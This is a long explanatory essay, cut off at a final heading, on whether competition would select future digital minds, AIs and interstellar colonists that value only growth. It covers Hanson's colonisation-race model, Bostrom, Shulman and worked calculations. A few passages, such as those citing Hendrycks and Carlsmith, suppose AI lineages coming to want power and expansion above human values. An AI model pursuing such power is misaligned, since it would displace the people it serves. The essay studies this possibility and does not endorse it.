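# Would Long-Run Competition Make Future Agents Give Up Their Values for Growth?

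## What does it mean to give up values for growth?

Several economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued, drawing on natural selection, that if competition goes on for long enough, the agents that reproduce and expand fastest will dominate. Suppose some agents put all their resources into growth, while others spend part of theirs on art, leisure, the welfare of strangers or anything else that doesn't help them grow. The first group and their descendants will own a growing share of the world, and given enough time they may own nearly all of it. The resulting civilisation could be enormous and technologically advanced but contain very little that its founders cared about.

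Much of the later discussion started with two models from the 1990s by the economist Robin Hanson, one of a race to colonise the stars and the other of an economy of copied human minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) raised the more general worry that evolution might go on producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls such an outcome an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". An evolutionary future is not bad by definition. The definition also excludes markets and elections that somebody set up on purpose, as well as compromises that fully satisfy nobody but are within the range that the dominant actors could have reached by bargaining.

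### Values, lineages and drift

An agent's final values are the things it wants for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else. Growth is a useful means to almost any goal, so a civilisation that wants to fill galaxies with happy people and one that wants only to spread will both seek energy and raw material, and an observer might struggle for a long time to tell them apart. A growth-maximiser is an agent of the second kind, which values only its own expansion. Several writers call it a "locust", though the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses the word in his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* and then regrets it, because it makes the agent sound like a pest before anyone has considered what its life is like. An agent that postpones its other goals until it has finished growing has not given them up, provided it eventually returns to them.

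A lineage is an agent together with its copies, descendants and designed successors. The term covers all of these because much of the literature concerns digital minds, which run as software. Some would be designed AIs, and others would be emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains that think and act as those people would. Bostrom points out that digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly and the copies would need no childhood, so their population might double in days or less.

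Value drift is change in final values along a lineage. The Alignment Forum's entry *Value drift* adds that the change is often unintended. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik observes that human values differ greatly from those of our fish ancestors. Tomasik calls the opposite condition goal preservation, in which an agent or civilisation prevents drift except for changes it approves of under its current goals. This exception covers people who change their minds after careful thought.

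### What selection needs

Selection here means the process by which faster-growing lineages come to hold a larger share of population or resources. Biologists and philosophers usually start from three conditions that Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* sets them out, individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and parents must pass the advantage on to their offspring. The cycle then has to repeat. A belief that raises growth can meet these conditions without any genetic difference, as long as parents teach it to their children. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose members oppose birth control and regard many children as a blessing. He cites a 1953 study which found that the average Hutterite woman gave birth to nine children.

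The Price equation, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, turns these conditions into a quantity. In its simplest form, where offspring resemble their parents on average, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a trait, such as the fraction of income that an agent reinvests in growth, w is the number of descendants the agent leaves, and a bar marks the population average. Each generation, the average trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the number of descendants, divided by the average number of descendants. If every agent reinvests the same fraction, or if the fraction reinvested is unrelated to the number of descendants, the covariance is zero and selection does not change the average trait.

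Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used this way of thinking to argue against the common idea that selection must continue wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of the essay, selection has large cumulative effects only if the trait stays correlated with fitness over many generations, inheritance is accurate, new variation keeps arriving, and births frequently replace a significant fraction of the population.

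I think this demanding list applies to only part of the worry. Building a complicated new adaptation requires all of those ingredients, but sorting among existing types requires far fewer.

Sorting needs no new variation. It can favour agents that already want only to grow, as long as they grow faster than their neighbours and pass on their aims. Bostrom argues that even if agents who care about other things could prevent every dangerous mutation, some people alive today would, given the chance, forgo leisure to copy themselves many times, and their copies would multiply.

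Accurate copying therefore has mixed effects. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) notes that selection requires variation but that the rate of variation must be limited, because a lineage that changes at random in every generation cannot keep an advantage. Perfect copying would end value drift within each lineage but would not affect the sorting between lineages.

For selection, the number of generations matters more than the number of years, as Dan Hendrycks (2023) stresses in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. Selection can act on those generations only if the copies differ in ways that affect their growth. Humans have had too few generations to adapt to modern conditions. Hardly anyone donates sperm or eggs as often as possible, although that would maximise their offspring, because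 human tastes took shape in a different environment. Bostrom (2009) expected selection to catch up if social and economic conditions somehow froze.

Selection can also preserve more than one type. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes cases in which each type spreads when it is rare and loses its advantage as it becomes common, so the population settles into a stable mixture.

### Drift, displacement and waste

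Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish three outcomes. Imagine a society of digital minds whose founders love music. In value drift, copies that care a little less about music get more work done and so leave more copies, until the founders' own successors have no interest in it. In displacement, the founders' lineage loves music as much as ever, but lineages that never cared for it have taken over nearly everything. In a wasteful race, everyone still loves music but spends so much on outrunning or outgunning everyone else that nobody has anything left for concerts.

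Assadi's paper makes much the same division between changes in what actors prefer, changes in which actors dominate, and large externalities (costs that fall on others). Carlsmith insists on separating displacement from waste, because agreement can help much more with waste. Everyone in a wasteful race would prefer that they had all held back, so each has a reason to sign a treaty if it can trust the others. But a growth-maximiser has no reason to sign a treaty to slow down, because it wants to burn resources to expand.

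Value drift raises a different difficulty because the agents it produces may have no complaint. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi expects future agents to find their own world reasonable, whatever it is like, so he asks what people would have chosen beforehand.

The three outcomes can also lead to one another. Bostrom describes agents who foresee that they will lose and cut back on what they enjoy before any rival overtakes them. They keep their values but act as if they valued only growth, and if the pressure never lifts, keeping those values may make little difference. Carlsmith suspects that agents under such pressure gain an edge by coming to want power for its own sake, which would turn a race into drift. An agent that does not mind drift may also displace one that does, because it doesn't use resources to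 prevent drift.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A lineage may lose its resources to rivals and die out, as species do, or it may survive, perhaps without shrinking, while its share of a growing total falls towards zero.

A worked example shows how far apart these can be. Two lineages start with equal holdings. One grows 10% per period; the other spends a little on something besides growth and manages 9.9%. After t periods, the faster lineage's share of the total is

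share = 1 / (1 + (1.099 / 1.10)^t)

The share reaches 99% when the faster lineage is 99 times as large as the slower one, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.099), or about 5,050 periods. The faster lineage holds about 52% after 100 periods and about 71% after 1,000. Reaching 99% takes about 14 years if a period is a day, and more than 125,000 years if it is a human generation of 25 years.

The faster lineage takes over sooner when the gap between the growth rates is larger. If the two lineages grow at 9% and 10% per period, the faster one needs only about 500 periods to reach 99% of the total. Starting out rare delays it surprisingly little. A lineage that begins with a millionth of the total and keeps the original advantage of 0.1 percentage points reaches 99% after roughly 20,000 periods.

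The slower lineage grows by 9.9% per period throughout, and nobody takes anything from it. By period 5,050 it would be about 10^207 times its original size. The example therefore cannot run to its end, since the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Two lineages that each began with a single atom would together use up all of those atoms by about period 1,930, when the faster one would hold about 85% of them. The real limit would come even earlier. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, as a power of elapsed time, whereas an unchecked population grows exponentially.

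If the slower lineage can then keep what it has, the shares stay fixed. If competition continues over a fixed total, every gain for the faster lineage is a loss for the slower one. At the same difference in growth, the slower lineage's holdings would eventually halve about every 760 periods, and it would slowly die out. Bostrom doubts that the slower agents could hold off expropriation forever. He thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they did, because the growth-maximisers would have consumed resources that others could have put to better use. The force of this objection depends on the values at stake. An agent that wants one flourishing community of a fixed size loses nothing when its share falls to 1% of a vast total, while an agent that wants as many happy lives as possible loses nearly everything.

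The example also assumes that the advantage stays constant for thousands of periods, which may not hold. In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge said that in nature, a species that does very well becomes a target, and other species evolve to counter it.

### The spread of farming

Assadi's historical example is the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. Farming yields more food from a given area of land, so farming societies could support larger populations. As these societies grew, they came into conflict with hunter-gatherers over territory and tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived in a farming society. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the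 human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity and Stone Age people had no way to coordinate on a choice.

Assadi presents the territorial account only as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, and concedes in the interview that no early farmer left a written explanation of the decision. Farming may also have been better than its reputation, in which case people would have welcomed the result even though they hadn't chosen it. And people born into farming villages may well have preferred them, even if their foraging ancestors would not have.

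Farming is also an imperfect example of losing values, because a forager who starts planting grain changes their livelihood but may go on loving the same people and fearing the same gods. It supports the claim that competition can determine how nearly everyone lives without anyone deciding it, but it is weaker evidence that competition removes final values. Industry later transformed the farming societies too. Assadi suspects that rapid technological change like this keeps any one set of practices from taking over completely, and that selection would have more time to work if technology stopped advancing.

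### The arguments in order

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) introduced the economics of copied minds, and his *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) introduced the colonisation race. Bostrom's 2004 paper argued that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control such evolution. Yudkowsky raised an objection about the conditions for selection in 2007, and Carl Shulman considered in 2010 how groups of emulations might act as "superorganisms".

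In 2014 Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* grouped many kinds of competitive trap under one name, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* raised the possibility that competing digital minds would lose consciousness. Hanson expanded his work on the emulation economy into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents, whatever their final values, can do about as well as their rivals by copying the rivals' strategies.

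In 2023 Hendrycks applied the logic of selection to AI development, and Assadi asked whether world government, agreement among many powers or strong defences could prevent an evolutionary future. In July 2025 Carlsmith argued that strategy-stealing may well fail against growth-maximisers. That December Millidge replied to Alexander, arguing that harsh competition had produced human kindness and cooperation and might do the same among AIs.

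## How would a race for unclaimed stars select the racers?

Hanson's model of the colonisation race began as a contribution to the search for alien civilisations. To explain why nobody had found any, several astronomers in the 1980s suggested that advanced societies outgrow the urge to expand. Michael Papagiannis thought that only societies that gave up material growth would survive, and that the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman were willing to assume zero population growth. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) called these ideas intuitive theories of society and proposed replacing them with economics.

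He was also interested in humanity's future, and a year earlier, in *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) had asked an online discussion list whether evolutionary pressure will change our descendants' values. The 1998 paper answers with a selection effect, an idea Hanson credits to a comment by Carl Feynman. Colonists may want many different things, but those at the edge of an expanding wave will be the ones who kept moving fastest, because slower colonists fall behind.

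### Seeds and oases

In the model, space is almost empty except for scattered "oases", such as stars, that hold useful resources. A seed lands at an oasis and turns the local material into a colony. The colony eventually launches more seeds, which each fly well past the nearest oases before landing. Dust grains, cosmic rays and internal faults destroy many seeds in flight. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it.

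A colony's success depends on how many live seeds it delivers to the next stop. Hanson writes this number, the growth factor, as

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v, h) · A(bx))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the distance a seed flies, and v is its speed, so x/v is the flight time.
- T is the time from one landing to the next. Subtracting the flight time leaves T − x/v, the time the colony spends growing at its oasis.
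- R is the stock of resources that the colony has built up after growing for that long, minus the fixed cost of a launching facility.
- h is the hardness of a seed, meaning its ability to survive the flight.
- C is the cost of launching one more seed, which depends on its speed and hardness.
- b measures how quickly the journey destroys seeds. It also depends on speed and hardness, and a harder seed has a lower b.
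- A is the number of seeds that a colony must launch for one to survive the trip, on average. It rises with b and with distance.

Dividing R by C gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives the number that arrive alive.

### Why the front settles at one survivor

At the leading edge, every oasis ahead is empty, so a seed that survives the flight can always find a place to land. A lineage there advances a distance x every T years, so its average speed is x/T. Hanson's condition for a stable leading edge is that colonists choose x, T, v and h to maximize x/T while keeping G at least 1.

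Suppose each colony at the front regularly sends out three seeds that survive to found new colonies, so that G = 3. One colony could launch a little earlier, with slightly fewer resources, or aim a little farther and accept more losses. Either change might lower its G to 2.9, but its descendants would be ahead of everyone else's and still multiplying, so they would eventually form a new front ahead of the old one. The same reasoning applies to any G above one, and a lineage with G below one dies out. Only G = 1 is stable, so on average exactly one of a colony's seeds survives to found a new colony, however many it launches.

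An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. After s years at its oasis, a colony can launch (s/10)^10 seeds. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one in e^x survives a trip of x light-years. The table gives the hop that leaves exactly one survivor for each of three lengths of stay.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Length of hop (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
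|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 58 | 4.1 | 23 | 17.5% |
| 27 | 21,000 | 9.9 | 47 | 21.2% |
| 60 | 60 million | 17.9 | 96 | 18.7% |

Colonists advance fastest on average if they stay at each oasis for about 27 years. Those who leave after 15 years fall behind because their hops are too short to make up for the time they spent building a colony, while those who stay 60 years lose time by waiting long after growth has slowed. The colonists who stay 60 years have far more seeds and resources per oasis, but this doesn't help them because only average speed matters at the front.

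Hanson uses the same condition to work out when colonists would launch. If the chance of destruction per light-year is constant, colonists at the front wait until growth at their oasis has started to slow. While growth stays rapid, waiting longer and then flying farther spreads the resources used to make seeds over more distance. He concludes that if humanity's first colonists roughly followed leading-edge strategies, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here had begun to slow, whereas growth rates have historically tended to rise.

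Suppose again that the danger per light-year is constant, and that a colony must launch a trillion plain seeds for one to arrive. If better shielding halves the danger per light-year, a seed's chance of survival becomes the square root of what it was, rising from one in a trillion to one in a million. Halving the danger again raises it to one in a thousand. A million seeds with the first improvement are therefore worth a trillion plain ones, so the colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each. Any other invention that halved the danger everywhere would be worth the same.

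### Behind the leading edge

Luck varies, and even colonists with the best strategy will sometimes launch late or land short. Most of the colonised universe eventually lies far behind the front, so Hanson also works out what happens there. The new difficulty is congestion, because a seed may survive its flight only to find that somebody else has taken its target. He assumes that colonists choose their strategies to satisfy

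U(here) = max [G · Q · U(there)]

U is the value of landing at a given place and time, and Q is the chance that a surviving seed finds an open oasis. U equals the number of child seeds that arrive, times Q, times the value of settling where they land.

As congestion increases, each generation stays longer at its oasis and tries to land at poorer kinds of oasis. If hardness is fixed, it also launches more seeds and sends them more slowly. Successive generations fall further behind the front on average, though their numbers grow, but they never become indifferent to speed. Given limits on what an oasis can provide and a minimum level of danger in flight, colonists will not tolerate growth below a certain rate, and some oases stay empty forever.

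If an oasis's main launch has reduced local growth, the colonists who remain also want to leave as soon as possible. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) identifies the fuel as the resources that let a seed grow quickly into a launching site. If seeds grow faster on comets than on asteroids, the wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets. Other resources don't help colonists get ahead, and those who stay to enjoy them fall behind the front.

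Hanson's claim that the stragglers would hurry depends on his assumption that they have kept the preferences of ancestors who raced at the front. But a colony a thousand light-years behind has almost no chance of returning to the front, so its descendants could lose interest in the race and take up slower pursuits without giving up anything they still had a realistic hope of winning.

The empty regions also make the model hard to test against the sky. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than one per cent of each star's light. This is equally consistent with no wave ever having come and with a wave that passed through and left starlight alone because collecting it takes too long. Hanson grants that nothing in astronomy is puzzling if expanding civilisations are extremely rare. His more distinctive predictions are a wall of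 activity at some distance, a shortage of the resources that support fast growth, and wreckage from failed seeds.

### Slower waves

A second wave of colonists, with quite different preferences, could live on what the first wave left. They might come from the same origin or from first-wave colonists whose preferences had changed. Hanson estimates how much this matters by comparing the volumes the two waves cover. If both spread from one point at steady speeds, each fills a sphere whose volume is proportional to the cube of its speed. A second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed has covered 0.79³, or about 49%, of the first wave's volume at any given time. If the second wave is much slower than that, only the first has reached most of the colonised region.

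The estimate gives little reason to ignore the second wave, which covers about 86% of the volume if it travels at 95% of the leading speed. If the first wave runs into another civilisation's territory and stops, the second can fill in everything behind it. In the 1999 exchange, Hanson agreed that there might also be third and fourth waves, and that long-staying life would eventually fill the whole region, only later than a naive analysis would suggest. The racers may therefore always lead the expansion while others end up with most of the space.

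### What the argument assumes

Each of the main assumptions supports a particular step, and the conclusion weakens in a different way when each one fails.

| Assumption | Step that depends on it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Colonists' values vary or can change, and descendants inherit them | Some colonists are willing to launch earlier or farther than the rest, and so are their children | The front keeps whatever pace the founders preferred |
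| Colonies act independently | A colony that prefers speed can act on its preference | A central authority can hold everyone to an agreed pace |
| Nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems | Arriving first is the way to gain an oasis | Slower colonists can keep systems reserved for them |
| Technology has stopped improving and all colonists share it | The functions R, C and A are fixed, so there is a single maximum speed for selection to find | Later and better ships can overtake the front |
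| The wave travels for long enough before it meets another | Small differences in speed add up over many generations | The front still contains a mixture of the founders' types |

Every colonist in the equations has the same preferences because the equations describe the state the race reaches after selection has removed most of the original variety. They therefore don't conflict with the first row.

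Hanson defends the property assumption because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He regards fixed technology as plausible once physical laws are well known and engineers have explored most designs. His more technical assumptions are that oases are alike and evenly spread, and that colonists are neutral about risk. He later allows for several types of oasis. In the special case where the danger of flight is exactly constant, risk neutrality implies that a seed in a congested region always does better to fly on than to land, so no seed ever lands. Hanson calls this result nonsensical and concludes that risk neutrality is a bad approximation in that case.

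His conclusion says that ignoring slower waves with different preferences is perhaps his most serious omission. He also says that later work should model attitudes to risk, property rights and other coordination among colonies, and the drift of preferences behind the front. He adds that the opening phase of colonisation needs separate treatment because technology would still be changing. These omissions matter a good deal for the question of values, because coordination could prevent the race, and drift or slower waves could fill the region behind the front with agents who have different values.

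### How many generations would the race last?

Biologists have watched this sort of selection happen on a small scale. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, released bean beetles at one end of rows of 144 connected dishes. In nine rows, the beetles bred wherever they walked. In nine others, the researchers shuffled the beetles at random after every move, keeping the number of males and females in each dish the same. Shuffling stopped fast walkers from gathering at the front and breeding with one another. After ten generations, the unshuffled populations had spread 8.9% farther on average than the shuffled ones, and their descendants had evolved to travel farther.

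The result supports Hanson's mechanism, since the dishes were identical and the beetles were sorted by position alone, with no new environment to adapt to. But chance also had a large influence. Speeds varied 41 times as much among the unshuffled rows as among the shuffled ones, and the two slowest rows in the experiment were unshuffled. One or two beetles often founded the population of a frontier dish, so a beetle of ordinary speed that happened to be there could pass its genes to all the beetles that came after. Ochocki and Miller contrast this with an experiment on plants that reproduce asexually, in which evolution made the speed of spread more uniform, probably because the fastest lineage took over. Seeds that copy themselves exactly would resemble the plants more than the beetles, which makes Hanson's prediction of a uniform front more plausible for digital colonists.

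Similar patterns occur outside the laboratory. *Living on the Edge*, a review of invasive species (Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues, 2026), reports that cane toads at the front of their spread across Australia are more mobile than those in long-settled areas, and that round gobies in North America and Europe show a similar gradient.

The number of generations in a colonisation race depends on how far a seed can fly. With hops of about 10 light-years, as in the example above, a lineage would go through about 10,000 generations to cross 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's result relies on such short hops. In a scheme he had worked out with Stuart Armstrong, a civilisation launches probes directly from its home system to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then sends copies to the stars around it. The probes reach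 each star in about two generations. Competition could still decide which group gets there first, but selection would have very few generations in which to refine the winners' values.

The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* argues that colonists would still race at speeds close to that of light. The author proposes probes that gather matter and reproduce in flight, carrying whole societies that keep improving their ships. He or she expects these to overtake probes that lie dormant until arrival, and predicts that colonists would use up a large proportion of all resources as fuel, a worse outcome than Hanson's. A reader objected that a moving probe must first bring any matter it collects up to its own speed. The author replied that probes could instead stop, but rarely enough to average more than 90% of light speed, and that they would then compete mainly to make fewer stops. Fewer stops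 would also mean fewer generations of colonies, so a race between ships that can safely travel very far would tend to reduce the number of rounds in which selection could act.

### What the 2008 essay changes

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson retold the model as a forecast of life a million years from now. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. He explicitly assumed that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in one voyage and that the fastest way to go a long distance is to stop often, which rules out Sandberg's later scheme. The essay also covers fronts that are still noticeably round, where colonists have a growing volume to fill and so slow down a little to let more than one seed survive.

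Coordination could slow the race. Hanson imagines a strong government that keeps every colonist to nearly the same personality for a million years, with each one working to prevent deviations in neighbours, descendants and future selves. If they all wanted to colonise slowly, they would. He calls the period that begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible the "crucial era". While the home system is still growing and inventing rapidly, it can send richer and more advanced ships to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows, reprisals become harder, and colonists who are far enough ahead can ignore them.

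According to the 1998 result about launch times, colonists who follow the fastest strategy would want to leave in earnest when growth at home begins to slow. That is also when the home system starts to lose its power to punish them.

Hanson's racers devote almost nothing to luxuries, since those resources could speed up their growth or travel. He compares their existence to the subsistence lives of wild animals and most people in history, but says they could still find value, nobility and happiness in it. Those who fall slightly behind come to favour risk, since a gamble that usually fails may be their only way back to the front. Intense competition between lineages might also favour close cooperation within each one. Hanson describes "threads" of related colonists who keep out predators and agree on targets so that their seeds don't collide at the same oasis.

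The essay's largest change is that a few colonists give up on the race and settle. In the 1998 paper, colonists hurry away and leave a nearly empty region. Hanson thinks settlers are likely because a lineage can divert a tiny fraction of its resources to them and remain competitive for a long time. They transform the region from "dead and empty to lively and full". Even if settlers remain at only a few oases, their descendants can spread to the deserted ones nearby.

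The penalty is small in the example with 27-year stays. If each colony at the front leaves 1% of its resources for settlers, it can make up for the missing seeds by staying about ten days longer before launch, which slows its lineage by roughly 0.06%. After 100,000 light-years, the lineage is about 58 light-years behind, or six hops. A long enough race would still remove this lineage from the front, but by then it would have left settlers at about 10,000 successive stops.

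Hanson assumes that these settlers can keep what they have. Travel takes so many resources that conquering a moderately developed oasis would use up more than it gained, although long-distance weapons might be able to destroy the oasis. The mix of colonists in a region long after the front has passed therefore depends on each type's share of the front and the fraction of its oases where it left settlers. Suppose that one lineage makes up 90% of the front and leaves settlers at one oasis in a thousand, while another makes up 10% and leaves them at one in fifty. The products are 0.0009 and 0.002, so the second lineage, though a minority at the front, ends up with about 69% of the settled oases.

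It is unclear what the settlers would be like. Hanson expects their behaviour to be somewhat arbitrary, since the race selects weakly against leaving anyone behind, and he sets aside later selection among them. That later selection could favour different traits, as it does in garlic mustard, an invasive plant that Haubrock and colleagues describe. At the front of its range, the plant puts more into poisoning unfamiliar competitors. Populations in the long-occupied core rapidly evolve to make less of the poison and put more into competing with one another. By analogy, settlers might lose the racers' obsession with speed and acquire some other competitive trait instead.

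### From behaviour to final values

The 1998 paper concludes that selection should make colonists at the leading edge "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". Its mathematics shows only that selection favours certain strategies, meaning combinations of distance, timing, speed and hardness. The quantity U describes how colonists must rank places and times to choose those strategies, but not why they want to be there. If a colony of music lovers postpones all concerts until the race is over, and launches the same seeds on the same day as a colony of growth-maximisers, the model treats the two colonies identically and selection favours them equally.

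In his 2008 essay, Hanson uses "personalities" to cover strategies, goals, plans and other tendencies. He says that his analysis works if there is enough variation among them, enough stability across generations and enough generations. This allows for colonists who might inherit only a fixed inclination to launch after a set number of years, with no thought of winning, as well as colonists who might want to win at any cost and calculate the best way to do it. The two kinds could behave alike on a uniform front. The difference would show if conditions changed, such as in the sparse region at the edge of a galaxy, because only the calculators would adjust.

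Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, adds a premise that would extend the argument from behaviour to final values. He says that evolution favours minds whose values make them act roughly as if they wanted many descendants, though only in the environments where selection took place. Humans do this through a mess of habits and desires. He argues that a simple, abstract goal would guide action better in diverse and changing environments, so with enough further evolution, our descendants would know directly that they value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

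The premise is plausible for some environments, but it fits the leading edge in the 1998 model poorly. Technology there never changes, the oases are alike, and every generation repeats the same cycle. Fixed habits would serve colonists well, and there would be little pressure to replace them with an abstract goal. The premise is more plausible for colonists who must cope with congestion or uneven terrain, but even there, an abstract plan to expand can serve some further purpose. The music lovers, for example, need stars for their concert halls, so they can reason about expansion as clearly as anyone.

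Hanson partly changed his mind in a later post, *More On Evolved Values*. He now compares the conscious mind to a press secretary whose job is to make a good impression. Agents gain allies by declaring that they hold certain things sacred, and different coalitions need different declarations, so the values that evolved agents profess may be closer to present human ones than he had thought. This changes his prediction of what such agents would say and consciously believe more than his prediction of what would drive them, because he still expects some part of each agent to want long-term influence above all.

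*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* generalises Hanson's argument by claiming that civilisations and agents whose values favour expansion will, other things being equal, control more of the universe. The better reason to doubt that this effect is strong, according to the post, is that agents with many different aims could colonise first to avoid falling behind, then pursue those aims afterwards. The post cites Carl Shulman's argument that colonists who want to fill the universe with flourishing lives would expand nearly as readily as those who want only to expand.

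Some values are easier to postpone than others. An agent that wants concerts can hold them later, but one that objects to polluting space, the post's own example, has to break its principle to race at all. One commenter raised the grimmer possibility that, if the most advanced technology could only be reached by creating minds that suffer, civilisations that refused to create them would lose to those that were willing. Selection at the front therefore threatens values that forbid certain ways of expanding more directly than it threatens hopes about how to use the resources gained. Somebody still has to act on those hopes, though, and a lineage that stays at the front can never stop to do it. In Hanson's model, only the colonists who drop out of the race have the time.

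## How much speed would other goals cost an expanding civilisation?

In 2012 Carl Shulman pointed out that even the colonists at the front would have time for other goals if the race ended. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time: the "Locusts", who maximise growth, and the "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. If the Locusts take nearly everything, hardly any of those lives will exist, but an even split that wasted nothing could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having the whole universe.

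Shulman expected something close to the even split. The Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn to welfare. Until then they act much as Locusts would, even burning whole star systems as fuel if the extra speed gains them more than it uses up. A seed launched early in the race may found a long line of colonies, so a slight gain in speed can justify using a huge amount of resources. The Eudaimonians would stop burning systems sooner than Locusts would, though, because little is left to claim towards the end and they have no reason to burn the last systems they reach.

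### The weight of the instructions

A self-copying probe must navigate, mine, build factories and launch more probes. Shulman supposed that the necessary AI and technical library might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and that instructions for later might add a billionth to this. Those instructions could describe what the colonists should eventually build, or tell the probe to obey messages sent later from home. Engines, shielding and machinery probably weigh far more than the memory, so he guessed that the extra data would slow the probe by about a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, which they could make up by launching four days earlier.

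The trillionth is a guess, but it looks reasonable because data can weigh very little. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, design their probes around a 30-gram self-copying machine and treat the storage density of DNA, about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, as physically plausible. At that density, a gigabyte of instructions would add about a third of a trillionth to the machine's mass. A good society may take more than a gigabyte to describe, but even a million gigabytes, which they estimate could record the connections in ten human brains, would add only about three parts in ten million.

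### Where the race ends

Shulman accepted that any speed penalty would be too large if the supply of unclaimed stars were endless, since the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe limits the supply by carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now can reach only galaxies that are currently within 16.5 billion light-years. There are about 20 billion of these, less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. Ships that maintain a fixed fraction of light speed can reach the same fraction of that distance, as measured today, so at 10% of light speed they could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

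The race would still be very long. Colonists travelling at light speed would reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. Anything leaving our Local Group of about 55 galaxies after roughly 150 billion years could never reach another group.

A civilisation without rivals loses little by delaying. Ord estimates that the reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion of its volume, so a delay of 10 million years would put only about 0.2% of it out of reach. But if the civilisation has a rival, arriving second may leave it with nothing. Over 10 billion light-years, leaving a year late delays arrival by as much as travelling one part in 10 billion slower.

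A speed penalty of e produces a lag of e times the distance travelled. Over 10 billion light-years, a penalty of one part in 2 billion produces a lag of 5 light-years, which is about a common distance between neighbouring stars. A penalty of one part in 1,000 produces a lag of 10 million light-years, which is about the typical spacing between galaxies at the density Ord uses.

The territory lost also depends on where the two civilisations begin. Suppose they launch together, travel in straight lines at nearly the speed of light, and keep whatever they reach first. Each then has an advantage on its own side of the sky. Let s be the distance between their homes, L the radius of the reachable universe, and q = eL/s, which compares the lag at the far edge with the distance between the homes. The slower side's share of the volume is

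share = ½(1 − ¾q) if q ≤ 1

share = 1/(8q³) if q > 1

| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Slower side's share, homes 10 light-years apart | Slower side's share, homes 10 million light-years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 44% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 2.8% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light-years | almost nothing | 49.9% |
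| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million light-years | almost nothing | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million light-years | almost nothing | 2.8% |

Shulman's guess of a one-trillionth speed penalty reduces the Eudaimonians' share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even if the Locusts start only ten light-years away. His guess could be too low by a factor of 100 without changing this result much, but an error of a factor of 1,000 would ruin the Eudaimonians. Civilisations from different galaxies can tolerate a far larger penalty.

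Two factions from the same solar system get no such protection, since neither starts closer to any target. If every voyage went exactly to plan, the slightly faster faction would reach every target first. Shulman argues that meteorite impacts, radiation from supernovas and the uneven spacing of stars would outweigh so small a difference. For example, if each faction's arrival times varied randomly with a standard deviation of one year, an average lag of 0.01 years would reduce the slower faction's share of first arrivals from 50% to about 49.7%. An average lag of ten years would leave it with almost none.

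### If dark energy fades

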